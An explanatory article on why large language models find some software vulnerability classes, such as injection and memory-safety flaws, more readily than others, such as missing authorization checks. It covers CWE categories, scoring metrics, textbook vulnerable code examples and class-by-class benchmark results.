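# Why large language models detect some vulnerability classes better than others, and how far to trust them in security review

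## Weakness classes and how a detector is scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read source code and report security flaws in it. Software companies and open-source projects use them for security review alongside older scanning tools and human auditors. How well the models do depends a good deal on the kind of flaw. The same model can find most of the injection flaws in a test but only a few of the missing authorization checks. In an injection flaw, a program passes an outsider's text into a database query or system command. When an authorization check is missing, the program never verifies that the person making a request is allowed to make it.

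*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) tested language models on JavaScript projects and found them strongest on "familiar, high-signal exploit shapes", including SQL injection, command injection and hard-coded passwords. Missing checks pose a different problem. *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?*, from the code-scanner company Semgrep, describes it as whether a model can reason about a security control that the code should contain but doesn't. Anyone who relies on a model's review needs to know which of these flaws it tends to miss, and that requires terms for the kinds of flaw and some simple arithmetic for scoring the model.

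### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and their catalogues

A weakness is a type of mistake, and a vulnerability is an instance of it that an attacker can exploit in a particular product. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". Building a database query by joining strings is a weakness wherever it happens, but it becomes a vulnerability only if an outsider can supply part of the query.

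MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that gives each weakness class a number, such as CWE-89 for SQL injection or CWE-862 for missing authorization. A CVE identifier instead refers to one specific vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. PentesterLab's *CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration)* gives the Log4j flaw of 2021 as an example. The flaw is CVE-2021-44228, and the weakness behind it is CWE-917, expression language injection. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, lists the CVEs and adds details such as a severity score, the affected products and a CWE label.

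Most research on detection uses those records. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticizes the usual method, which starts from a CVE, finds the code change that fixed it, and treats the old version of each changed function as vulnerable and the new version as sound. Mistakes in the records therefore carry over into the tests.

Labeling is also falling behind the number of new CVEs. CVE submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). The agency added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, its highest annual total, but since April 15, 2026 it has done so only for those that meet its priority criteria. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's disclosures had passed 100,000 by mid-November, so a large share of them will probably lack a NIST label.

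CWE entries form a hierarchy with four levels, from broadest to narrowest: pillar, class, base and variant. The pillar Incorrect Calculation (CWE-682) describes a mistake without specifying where it occurs. Path traversal (CWE-22), in which a crafted file name reaches outside the permitted directory, is a base. Use of sizeof() on a Pointer Type (CWE-467) is a variant because it applies only to languages with pointers. Two datasets can correctly file the same flaw under different entries, such as injection in general (CWE-74) and SQL injection.

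Entries also overlap when one weakness causes another. If a program miscalculates a buffer's size through an integer overflow (CWE-190), the result can be a buffer overflow (CWE-120). MITRE calls such a sequence a chain, and this one is common enough to have its own number, CWE-680. A detector that reports CWE-120 where the record has CWE-190 has arguably found the bug, but strict scoring counts the answer as wrong. The wording of entries makes the categories even less distinct. In MITRE's *CWE Mapping Guidance*, "missing" means that the developer never attempted a protection, "incorrect" means that the attempt failed, and "improper" covers either. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2025) recommends reading class-by-class results as relative indicators, partly because the categories differ so much in breadth.

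### Three families of weakness

Three broad families cover most of the classes that matter here. They are a convenience and not part of CWE.

In a data-flow weakness, attacker-controlled input reaches a dangerous operation unchecked:

```python
def find_user(request):
    name = request.args["name"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` as a name changes the logic of the query, and the database returns every user. Security engineers call the entry point (here, on the second line) the source and the dangerous operation (on the fourth) the sink. The fix is to pass the name to the database separately, as a parameter, so it can never act as a command. Command injection, path traversal and cross-site scripting (planting a script in a page that other people view) belong to the same family.

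In a memory-safety weakness, a program reads or writes memory it should not. The languages most exposed are C and C++, which leave memory management largely to the programmer:

```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

`strcpy` copies characters until it reaches a zero byte, regardless of the destination's size. A name of 16 or more characters overruns `buf` and overwrites whatever is next to it in memory. Use after free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, belongs to the same family.

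A missing-protection weakness consists in the absence of a check the program should make:

```python
@login_required
def cancel_payment(request, payment_id):
    payment = Payment.get(payment_id)
    payment.cancel()
```

The first line checks that the user has logged in (authentication). The code never checks that the payment belongs to that user (authorization), so anyone with an account can cancel anyone else's payment by changing the number. Practitioners call this an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR.

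A real flaw from 2026 is similar. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) describes a function for cancelling payments in the content management system PublicCMS. The function checked that the payment belonged to the current site and had the right status, but not that it belonged to the person cancelling it (CVE-2026-2010). Each line of such a function works correctly, but whether it needs another line depends on a business rule, which is one reason this family is hard for a reader who has only the code.

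The boundaries are not sharp. The `strcpy` example is also a data-flow weakness if the name arrives over a network, and the SQL example could also be described as a missing check. The practical difference is that both contain an identifiable dangerous operation, while `payment.cancel()` is what the function is meant to do. Some flaws fit none of the three classes. Liu and Böhme's other main example is a login function that returned the same error for an unknown email address and a wrong password, as good practice recommends, but ran the slow password calculation only for addresses that existed. An attacker could tell which accounts were real by timing the responses.

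### Ways of using a model

The simplest arrangement is to give the model one function and ask whether the function is vulnerable. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) covers 227 studies published between January 2020 and June 2025. In 156 of them, the model was asked for a yes-or-no answer. In 90 it had to pick the weakness class, and in 27 it was asked about one named class at a time (some studies did more than one of these).

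A single function often doesn't show whether the code is vulnerable. Liu and Böhme point out that a function may use a pointer without checking it and still be safe, because every caller checks the pointer first. In a second arrangement, the model therefore sees the function together with its repository, the full collection of a project's code, and can look up callers, configuration and access rules. In the third, the model works as an agent that can also build and run the program. It can suspect a flaw, write an input that should trigger it, and watch what happens. If a memory checker reports a crash, the agent has an oracle, a mechanical test that shows the flaw is real. A score from the first arrangement is a poor guide to performance in the third.

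Detectors also differ in how they are trained. Researchers fine-tune a model by continuing its training on code samples labelled vulnerable or sound, which changes its weights. When they only prompt a model, they describe the task, perhaps with a few examples, and the weights stay the same. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned five open models of up to 7 billion parameters, only prompted OpenAI's GPT-4, and did both with GPT-3.5.

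Whether a model is prompted or fine-tuned can change its score considerably. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5 found 61.1% of the flaws in PyVul, a set of real flaws in Python packages, when prompted and 81.3% after fine-tuning. The choice also affects how uneven detection can be explained. A shortage of labelled examples for a weakness class directly affects a fine-tuned model, whereas a prompted model draws on general training data that nobody outside its developer has tallied by class.

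### The scores

Suppose a test contains 100 patched pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The detector classifies each of the 200 functions separately. A selective detector might flag 60 of the vulnerable versions and 20 of the repaired ones.

Recall is the share of real flaws that it reports, 60 out of 100. Precision is the share of its reports that are real flaws: 60 out of 80, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of sound samples that it wrongly flags, here 20 out of 100. F1 combines the first two into one number, their harmonic mean:

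F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With 75% and 60% this comes to 67%.

Pair-correctness is the share of pairs in which both verdicts are right, so calculating it requires the results for each pair. Ding and colleagues proposed this scoring for their dataset PrimeVul. They sort every pair into one of four outcomes: both right, both flagged, neither flagged, or reversed (only the repaired version flagged). Suppose the selective detector gets both verdicts right in 45% of pairs, flags both versions in 15%, flags neither in 35%, and reverses 5%. Its pair-correctness is then 45%. The table compares this detector with a program that flags everything and with the average result of a coin toss.

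| Detector | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | F1 | Pair-correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60% | 75% | 20% | 67% | 45% |
| Flags everything | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The program that flags everything has perfect recall and the same F1 as the selective detector, but its output gives the user no information. Of the five scores, pair-correctness and the false positive rate show this most clearly.

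Real systems come close to flagging everything. Rajan's system, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and published in February 2026, runs four reviewing agents and flags a sample if either the security agent or the correctness agent reports a problem. It reached 82.7% recall on PyVul, the best result on that test at the time, but it also flagged 85.0% of the repaired samples. Its F1 was 61.4%, while flagging all 202 samples would have scored 66%. Rajan defends the high false alarm rate by arguing that a missed flaw can lead to a breach, while a false alarm takes up only a reviewer's time. That is a fair point, but it is also an argument for flagging every sample.

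Results on patched pairs can be checked for consistency, because recall minus the false positive rate always equals the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed ones. Pairs with both versions flagged add equally to recall and the false positive rate, so they cancel out. For the selective detector, 60% recall minus a 20% false positive rate equals 45% correct pairs minus 5% reversed pairs. When recall and the false positive rate are about equal, as in Rajan's case, the detector gets pairs backwards about as often as it gets them right.

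Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common flaws are in the test. Suppose the selective detector scans a codebase of 10,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable. With the same recall and false positive rate, it finds 6 flaws and raises 1,998 false alarms, so its precision falls from 75% to 0.3%.

Rarity also makes plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, close to useless. PrimeVul's test portion holds 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 sound ones, so a program that never raises an alarm is right 97.3% of the time. StarCoder2, an open model that Ding and colleagues fine-tuned in 2024, scored 97.0% but judged only 2.3% of pairs correctly. StarCoder2 is long out of date, but *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) still used PrimeVul's 5,480 pairs to compare detection systems in September 2026.

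Scores with the same name can measure different things. *TREAT* (2025) shows the model both versions of a function at once, so the model can compare them, which a reviewer of new code cannot do. Liu and Böhme count a flaw as found only if the explanation fits the known cause. By that standard, their tool Creed found 39 of 50 recent vulnerabilities in October 2026, producing 7.9 reports for each match. Snyk's test measures recall against the findings of Snyk's own scanner, so a model gets no credit for finding a real flaw that the scanner missed.

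In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), two general-purpose coding agents, one of them OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, scanned whole repositories. They averaged 59.55% recall (131 of 220) and 32.19% precision (131 of 407 warnings), so they missed about 40% of the vulnerabilities, and about 68% of their warnings were false alarms.

Confusing precision with recall can reverse a ranking of weakness classes. An article on DZone credits Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a "22% true positive rate" on IDOR, far better than on other kinds of flaw, and adds that AI struggled with data flows. In statistics, true positive rate means recall, but this figure is evidently precision, since Semgrep reports that 78% of Claude's IDOR findings in its first study were false positives. About one in five of its IDOR reports was therefore real, but the figure doesn't show how many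 IDORs Claude missed. A model's reports of missing checks can be more reliable than its reports of injection flaws even if it overlooks most of the missing checks.

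## What a reviewer must know to find each class

Even a model trained on equal numbers of correctly labeled examples of every weakness class would probably find some classes more easily than others, because they require different amounts of information, some of which isn't in the code. The difficulty depends largely on how far apart the relevant lines are and whether the flaw is something present or something missing. It also depends on whether the violated rule applies to all programs or only to this one, and whether an oracle can confirm a suspected flaw.

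### Distance between the relevant lines

A call to MD5, an outdated hash function, is a weakness contained in a single line. In a simple SQL injection, the source and the sink are often a few lines apart. Other flaws depend on code that the reviewer may not have open.

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) examined 300 functions that three popular datasets label as vulnerable. Two security researchers confirmed that 151 of them were vulnerable, but could not identify any of the vulnerabilities from the function's code alone. Most of these vulnerabilities depended on the behavior of another function (43–52%, depending on the dataset) or on the arguments that callers pass (40–47%). For example, one function in the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite crashes only if a caller passes zero as the divisor.

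The researchers did not sort the functions by class, so their result can't show that one class needs more context than another. But it suggests that flaws differ in how far beyond a function a reviewer must look. Checking one function's callers may take a minute, but other flaws involve code across much of a program.

The blog post *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a long chain of this kind in Little CMS, a color-management library. One function checks that an image's pixel format matches its color space, but it accepts a wildcard format without comparing the number of color channels. A crafted file can therefore specify 13 channels where the library expects one. The program stores the mismatch as ordinary integers, and a loop in a different source file later reads 13 times from a buffer meant for a four-byte pixel. The check looks sound when read on its own, and nothing in the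 second function gives a reader reason to doubt the number of channels.

In a race condition, two pieces of code running at the same time interfere with each other, so no single path through the program contains the whole flaw. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) gives an example whose fix looks trivial inside the function, but the reason for the fix lies in other functions and in what runs concurrently.

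### Something present or something absent

A reviewer can search for `strcpy`, for MD5 or for queries assembled from strings, but a missing check leaves no code to search for. Every function lacks countless checks, almost all of them unnecessary, so the reviewer must first work out which checks it needs and then notice that one is missing.

A buffer overflow also results partly from the lack of an adequate check, but an experienced reader can see the write and knows to ask how long the data can be, whereas a call like `payment.cancel()` offers no such cue. A faulty check can be harder to spot than a missing one because it looks like protection, as in Little CMS.

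### General and particular rules

No C program should write past the end of a buffer, so a model can learn that rule once and apply it to every C program. A rule such as "only the owner may publish" is correct only for some programs.

Liu and Böhme sorted their 50 recent vulnerabilities into three groups. A general pattern of the kind conventional scanners use could describe 22 of them. Another 7 needed someone to name the program's own sources or sinks. The remaining 21 depended on things like the application's access policy or whether a check was adequate. Their tool Creed, which has Claude Sonnet 4.6 read one function at a time, found 18 of the 22, 6 of the 7 and 15 of the 21. The same model with a plainer prompt and its thinking mode on found 16, 6 and 12.

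Both gaps are in the expected direction (82% against 71% for Creed, 73% against 57% for the plainer prompt), but two or three more finds in the last group would close them. A multi-agent system using the same model did slightly better on the last group (9 of 21) than on the comparison group (8 of 22).

One reason the gap isn't larger may be that general security practice covers many particular rules. Creed spotted the missing ownership check in PublicCMS from the function alone, because hardly any website would let one user cancel another's payment. It missed CVE-2026-32761, in which a user without permission to download a file could still share it. Whether sharing should require download permission is a decision for the application's designers, not a matter of general practice. Three of Creed's 11 misses required such application-specific knowledge. The hardest missing-authorization flaws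 to find are therefore probably those that break an unusual rule, and missing ownership checks of the ordinary kind should be easier.

### Confirmation by an oracle

A memory checker detects an illegal read or write whatever the program is meant to do. Tests can also detect SQL injection fairly reliably, since a crafted input makes the database return rows that it shouldn't. A race condition may appear only when two operations coincide within microseconds, so a hundred clean runs prove little. Weak cryptography causes no failure, because code that uses MD5 still computes the hash correctly. A reviewer can instead check the code against a list of outdated algorithms, which works fairly well, but the list can't show whether a particular hash protects anything. For example, MD5 is harmless when it's used to name files in a cache.

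If a program lacks an authorization check, a tester can log in as one user and publish another user's draft. Nothing crashes, and the program reports success. The tester can identify this as a vulnerability only once somebody has stated that the request should fail.

A written rule can thus supply the missing test. In property-based testing, a developer states a property that should always hold, and a tool generates inputs to look for a counterexample. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that infers such properties from Python code and its documentation, then writes and runs the tests. Anthropic, where several of them work, considers this method suitable for finding many of the logic bugs behind security vulnerabilities.

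CODE-AUGUR, a 2026 system from the National University of Singapore, applies a similar idea to security audits. When its model judges a piece of code to be safe, it must write the invariants behind that judgment as assertions in the source code. A fuzzer, a program that generates many test inputs, then tries to violate them. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes an example from GPSD, a program that reads data from satellite receivers. The model had asserted that the number of visible satellites must stay below the capacity of an array. After the maintainers fixed an overflow in one function, the memory checkers stopped reporting errors, but the assertion still failed because about ten drivers were copying unchecked values into the same variable.

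However, if a model misinterprets what a program should do, such as its access policy, the assertions it writes will contain the same mistake. Current models also produce mostly simple invariants, such as bounds on integers. These help most with memory-safety weaknesses, which already had the best oracle.

### Six classes compared

The ratings below describe a typical case of each class, and individual flaws can differ a good deal.

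| Weakness class | Distance | Present or absent | Rule | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | Short to medium; often one function | Present: a query built from input | General | Good: a crafted input changes the result |
| Buffer overflow (CWE-120) | Medium; the size or length often comes from elsewhere | A visible write without an adequate limit | General | Strong: a memory checker |
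| Use after free (CWE-416) | Long; release and later use are often in different functions | Present: a use that follows a release | General | Strong, if an input triggers the right sequence |
| Race condition (CWE-362) | Long; involves code that runs concurrently | Usually absent: a lock or similar protection | Mixed; which lock protects which data is particular | Partial: depends on timing |
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | Very short; often one line | Present: an outdated algorithm | General, though the purpose matters | No failure at run time, but a list of algorithms helps |
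| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | Long; policy and similar functions are elsewhere | Absent | Particular | Only after someone states the rule |

Missing authorization rates poorly in every column. Use after free is hard to notice but easy to confirm, so its detection rate should depend heavily on whether the model can run the program. Running the program should make little difference to detecting weak cryptography.

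### A permission check that ignores the draft

Invenio is a software framework for research repositories. A deposit begins as a draft, and publishing turns it into a record. Until December 2021 the publishing method worked roughly like this, with some names simplified:

```python
def publish(self, id_, identity):
    self.require_permission(identity, "publish")
    draft = self.find_draft(id_)
    self.validate(draft)
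    return self.make_record(draft)
```

The repaired version, which fixed CVE-2021-43781, loads the draft first and hands it to the check:

```python
    draft = self.find_draft(id_)
    self.require_permission(identity, "publish", record=draft)
```

According to the maintainers' advisory, *GHSA-xr38-w74q-r8jv* (OSV, 2021), any logged-in user of a default InvenioRDM installation could publish other people's drafts. The attacker had to know the draft's identifier, and the draft's required fields had to be filled in. Publishing the draft this way didn't change its contents. The advisory lists the flaw under both missing authorization (CWE-862) and incorrect authorization (CWE-863), which is reasonable because a check exists but doesn't cover the draft.

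The check runs before the draft is available and never receives its identifier. A reader who has only the first version can therefore be sure that the outcome doesn't depend on which draft the user picked, but not whether it should.

Invenio's *Usage* guide explains that each installation can set its own policy on who may do what. NRP is a Czech repository platform that uses Invenio, and an example in its *Permissions* documentation lets a group of uploaders publish theses. If group membership is the only requirement, every uploader may publish every draft and the original method is sound.

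Even when a policy lets only owners publish, a reviewer must know how the ownership check handles a missing record. The check shown in Invenio's guide reads the list of owners directly from the record. Without a record it would raise an error and nobody could publish, which would be an obvious malfunction but not a security hole. The check in the package Invenio-RDM-Records instead admits any logged-in user if it receives no record. The same line in `publish` can therefore be correct, broken or exploitable, depending on a few lines in another package.

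Someone reading only the function can report only that if the right to publish depends on the draft, this method fails to enforce it. That conditional finding is worth reporting, but someone else must still check whether the condition holds. Liu and Böhme checked the first finding that Creed produced for each of their 50 functions, and 13 were false alarms. In 10 of those, the model had correctly identified the dangerous condition, but a caller or another guard ruled it out.

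A reader with the whole repository can find more evidence. *DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026), which uses the case to motivate an agent that searches repositories, points out that the sibling methods `read_draft`, `edit` and `delete_draft` all pass `record=draft` to the permission check. It also notes that the default policy for publishing is `[AnyUser()]`, so the check on its own restricts nobody. The sibling methods are the stronger evidence, because their developers made permission depend on the draft in all three, which shows that they intended a stronger check. The default policy shows how weak the check is, but not that anyone wanted a stronger one, since it would still admit everyone after the repair.

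### Learning the rules from similar code

Comparing code with similar code in the same system is an old technique. In 2001, Engler, Chen and colleagues used it in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* to find hundreds of bugs in Linux and OpenBSD without knowing the systems' rules beforehand. Most of those rules were undocumented conventions among hundreds or thousands of developers.

Engler and colleagues treated code as evidence of what its programmers believed, and used the term "MUST beliefs" for beliefs that the code directly implies. For example, a programmer who dereferences a pointer must believe that it is not null. One Linux driver checked whether a pointer was null and, if it was, used that same pointer to print an error message. The use contradicts the check, so a reviewer can prove the bug from those two lines alone.

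A MAY belief could be a coincidence. If a function takes a lock before it changes a variable, the lock may protect that variable, or the variable may just happen to be nearby. The tool therefore counts how often the apparent rule holds and calculates

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of places where the rule could apply, e is the number where the code follows it, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, usually set at 0.9. A high z means that the rule is probably real and the exceptions are probably bugs. A rule that holds in 999 of 1,000 places scores 10.4, one that holds in 99 of 100 scores 3, and one that holds in 9 of 10 scores 0.

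The approach covers several of the classes in the table, since counting can suggest which lock protects which variable, which functions free memory, and which security check should come before which operation. Looking for contradictions between beliefs also exposed 35 security holes in how the two systems handled pointers supplied by user programs. In one group of interchangeable Linux functions, 55 treated such a pointer as untrusted, while two used it directly.

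Counting needs many examples, though. With the three siblings that Sun and Meng name, the rule "pass the draft to the permission check" holds in three places out of four. Its score is (0.75 − 0.9) / 0.15 = −1, so the real flaw in Invenio would have ranked far down the list. A human reader finds three siblings persuasive because the methods do similar things to the same kind of object, and a language model can use that similarity too. *From Uncertainty to Belief* (Kremenek, Twohey, Engler and colleagues, 2006) had already moved beyond simple counts by combining several kinds of evidence about a rule. Creed, a more recent descendant, relies on the model's knowledge of security practice and needs no siblings.

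Comparison fails when every sibling has the same flaw. If `read_draft`, `edit` and `delete_draft` had also left out the draft, none of the four methods would have stood out. If only one of the four had passed the draft, the correct method would have looked like the mistake. Engler and colleagues usually discard a rule that the code breaks more often than it follows, reasoning that programmers are usually right.

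Shared flaws are a realistic worry because developers copy code. Engler and colleagues found the same failure to release a lock in five device drivers, and one use of freed memory in seven places. They could catch these errors because enough code elsewhere in Linux was correct. In a small application whose only developer never thought about ownership, there may be no correct example to compare with. A reviewer then needs a written policy or a good sense of what such applications normally allow. Sibling methods can also differ for good reasons. For example, a method that creates a new draft has no existing owner to check.

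### Predictions

If these demands explain much of the difference in detection between classes, the following predictions should hold when researchers test the same model on comparable flaws from each class. The test has to be hard enough, since a model that finds nearly every flaw will show no gaps between classes.

- Training on equal numbers of correctly labeled examples should narrow the gaps between classes without closing them. If missing authorization then becomes as easy to find as SQL injection, scarce or faulty training data was the main cause.
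- Access to the relevant code elsewhere in the repository should help most with use after free, race conditions and missing authorization, and very little with weak cryptography. Similar gains in every class would count against distance as an explanation.
- A written statement of the program's access rules should raise recall on missing authorization much more than on buffer overflows, whose rule the model already knows. At least one test has supplied models with such rules. If they make no difference, ignorance of the rule wasn't the obstacle.
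- The ability to run the program should improve results most for memory-safety weaknesses, especially precision, because the agent can drop suspicions that it fails to confirm. Missing authorization should gain little until someone states the rule. An equal gain without a stated rule would contradict the argument about oracles.
- Removing an ownership check from the sibling methods should make a model less likely to notice that the target method lacks one. If recall stays the same, the model isn't learning the rule from the siblings, and its success must come from general knowledge or surface cues.

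## Benchmark results class by class

Checking those predictions requires comparing one model on similar flaws from every class, which published tests rarely do. The tests use different models, programming languages and tasks, and the easiest class is injection in some and memory-safety weaknesses in others. Most of the tested models are also much weaker than the best models of December 2026, so the scores show how uneven detection was in particular tests, not what a current model can find.

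### Injection at the top: scanner alerts in Java

In 2025, Iranmanesh and colleagues asked ten models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to separate real flaws from false alarms among alerts from CodeQL, a scanner that analyzes code without running it. CodeQL had raised 1,974 alerts in ten weakness classes on the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of short artificial Java programs. Of these alerts, 1,449 were real and 525 were false. For each alert, the model received the code on the path from source to sink and 10 to 20 rules about risky and harmless patterns in that class.

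The strongest models had close to perfect F1 scores on command injection, SQL injection and XPath injection, in which an attacker alters a query over an XML document. They were also reliable on cross-site scripting. Only GPT-5 and Grok 4 kept high scores on weak cryptography and on trust-boundary violations (CWE-501), in which a program mixes trusted and untrusted data. Other models' scores on those two classes fell to near zero.

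These F1 scores appear to measure how well a model recognizes false alarms. On a second set of alerts, from real projects, GPT-5's recall was 0.9142, or 32 out of 35, which matches the set's 35 false alarms rather than its 23 real flaws. A near-zero score on weak cryptography therefore probably means that the model accepted almost every false alarm as a real flaw, not that it overlooked outdated algorithms. The test leaves out any flaw that CodeQL missed, so it can't show how many flaws a model would find by itself.

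The number of false alarms varies widely by class, from 207 for SQL injection to none for weak random numbers and insecure cookies. Weak cryptography has 54 and trust-boundary violations have 24. The near-perfect result on XPath injection is based on only 7.

### Memory safety at the top: functions in C and C++

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a different ranking in *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities*. They fine-tuned five open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on material produced with the help of larger models, then tested them on 30 weakness classes in real code. The fine-tuned models averaged 74% accuracy on memory-safety weaknesses, which the researchers rate as strongly detected. They attribute this to the flaws being more explicit in the code and requiring less context. The models were less effective on race conditions and cryptographic flaws,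 which often require reasoning across several parts of a program.

Fine-tuning also raised scores on some classes and lowered them on others. The best of the five models, Mistral-7B, reached 73.3% accuracy overall, but its score fell from 98% to 84% on null pointer dereferences, in which a program uses a pointer that refers to nothing.

A stricter test of C and C++ code gives no clear ranking. Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, built VentiVul from 200 Linux and Chromium vulnerabilities that became public from May 2025 onward. It contains 263 patched pairs in 39 weakness classes. They tested four open models from 2024 and 2025, with 16 to 32 billion parameters, on one function at a time.

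None of the models reached 6% pair-correctness, whereas random guessing would average 25%. Mistral-Small-24B did best, with about 15 correct pairs when its prompt included a few solved examples. The models mostly labeled both versions as not vulnerable. Without examples, they flagged a vulnerable function in only 5% to 34% of the 200 vulnerabilities.

Lu and Lagaisse also compared the five most common classes. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite did best on several, including out-of-bounds writes and null pointer dereferences, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did best on out-of-bounds reads. No model did well on all five. About 15 correct pairs were spread over 39 classes, so the score for a class can depend on one or two pairs, and such small differences are weak evidence of which classes are easier.

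### One model, two rankings

The clearest reversal comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025), in which Shu, Fu and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on real functions in C, C++, C#, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python. In one task, the model judged whether a function was vulnerable. In the other, it received a function known to be vulnerable and had to identify the faulty lines. They tried the model with and without fine-tuning for each task, and with and without three solved examples in the prompt.

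The table adds up the class results for the fine-tuned model with examples. The function scores measure accuracy, not recall, because they count correct verdicts on both vulnerable and sound code.

| Family | Classes included | Correct verdict on a function | Correct lines identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | CWE-119, 125, 416, 476, 787 | 178 of 233 (76%) | 28 of 91 (31%) |
| Data flow | CWE-22, 77, 78, 79, 89, 94 | 298 of 385 (77%) | 96 of 160 (60%) |
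| Missing or faulty protection | CWE-287, 306, 352, 862, 863 | 218 of 282 (77%) | 59 of 101 (58%) |

The model scores practically the same on all three families when it judges whole functions. When it has to identify the vulnerable lines, its score on memory-safety weaknesses drops to about half its score on the other two families. The drop is largest for out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787), where 34 of 41 verdicts were correct but only 1 of 16 weaknesses was correctly located. Among classes with enough samples to compare, out-of-bounds writes fall from second place to last place.

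Shu and colleagues count a line as faulty if the developers' fix changed or removed it, which may explain part of the drop. A fix for an out-of-bounds write may correct a size calculation well above the write, in which case a model that points to the write itself gets no credit. With cross-site scripting, the fix is more likely to change the line that inserts the attacker's text into the page. The low line score is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o failed to understand the memory errors.

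Prompting alone also changed the order. Without fine-tuning, adding three examples to the prompt had very different effects on different classes:

| Class | Correct lines, no examples | Correct lines, three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 0 of 28 | 9 of 28 |
| Improper authentication (CWE-287) | 0 of 37 | 19 of 37 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 9 of 85 | 46 of 85 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 5 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
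| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

SQL injection has the highest score of the five classes when the prompt contains no examples, but ranks fourth when examples are added. The code and the model's weights were the same in both cases, so a claim that GPT-4o "can't find" path traversal flaws would have been true for only one of the prompts.

However, the examples may have revealed some of the answers. For each test function, Shu and colleagues picked the three most similar functions from the training data. They split the data at random within each language, and it contains more than twice as many vulnerable functions as CVEs, so functions repaired in the same way by the same fix could end up in both the training and test sets. A model shown how the developers changed one function can guess which lines they changed in its near-copy.

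The function task shows signs of a related problem. Its data includes each repaired function before and after the fix, so the most similar example will often be the other version of the same function, with the opposite label. A model that copied the example's label would score below the 50% expected from guessing. With examples but no fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 scored 36% and DeepSeek-Coder 39%. The fine-tuned GPT-4o scored 72% with examples and 59% without them, and part of that difference may come from being able to compare the two versions.

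### Where the rankings agree

*Understanding the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Detecting Security Vulnerabilities* (Khare, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, on 5,000 samples of artificial and real code in Java and C/C++. The table shows its results beside the others.

| Study | Models | Code | Task | Samples per class | Easier | Harder |
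|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | Ten, including GPT-5 and Grok 4 | Artificial Java | Judge a scanner's alert | 22–479 alerts | Command, SQL and XPath injection | Weak cryptography, trust-boundary violations |
| Khare and colleagues | 16, from 2023–24 | Artificial and real Java, C and C++ | Judge a code sample | 200 on average | Command injection, null pointer dereference, simple out-of-bounds access | Out-of-bounds access through C++ structures and pointers |
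| Wei and colleagues | Five small fine-tuned models | Real C and C++ | List the flaws in a code sample | Varies; the larger classes only | Memory safety | Race conditions, cryptography |
| Shu and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-4o | Real code in seven languages | Judge a function | 1–198 | Integer overflow, out-of-bounds write | Server-side request forgery, improper input validation |
| Shu and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-4o | Real code in seven languages | Identify the faulty lines | 1–85 | Command injection, cross-site scripting | Out-of-bounds write, other buffer errors |
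| Lu and Lagaisse | Four open models, from 2024–25 | Real C and C++ | Judge both halves of a patched pair | About 7 pairs on average | No stable order | No stable order |

Results are most consistent for command injection, which ranks high in three of the six rows. In the fourth row, GPT-4o judged 12 of 15 such functions correctly. Cryptographic flaws rank low in both studies that report them separately, although the two strongest models of 2025 handled them well. Out-of-bounds writes are among the easiest classes in one row and among the hardest in another.

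Missing authorization should be among the hardest classes to find, but there is hardly any data on it. The OWASP alerts include no cases, and Shu and colleagues had only one test function for each task. GPT-4o gave the right verdict but identified the wrong lines, so the class scores 100% in one of their tables and 0% in the other.

### Language, artificial code or the task

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies used different programming languages and so did not rank the same classes. The OWASP Benchmark is written in Java, which manages memory for the programmer, so it has no buffer overflows to compare with SQL injection. The 30 classes that Wei and colleagues tested in C and C++ don't include SQL injection. The findings that injection is easiest to detect and that memory safety is easiest can therefore both be true, each for the code it was tested on.

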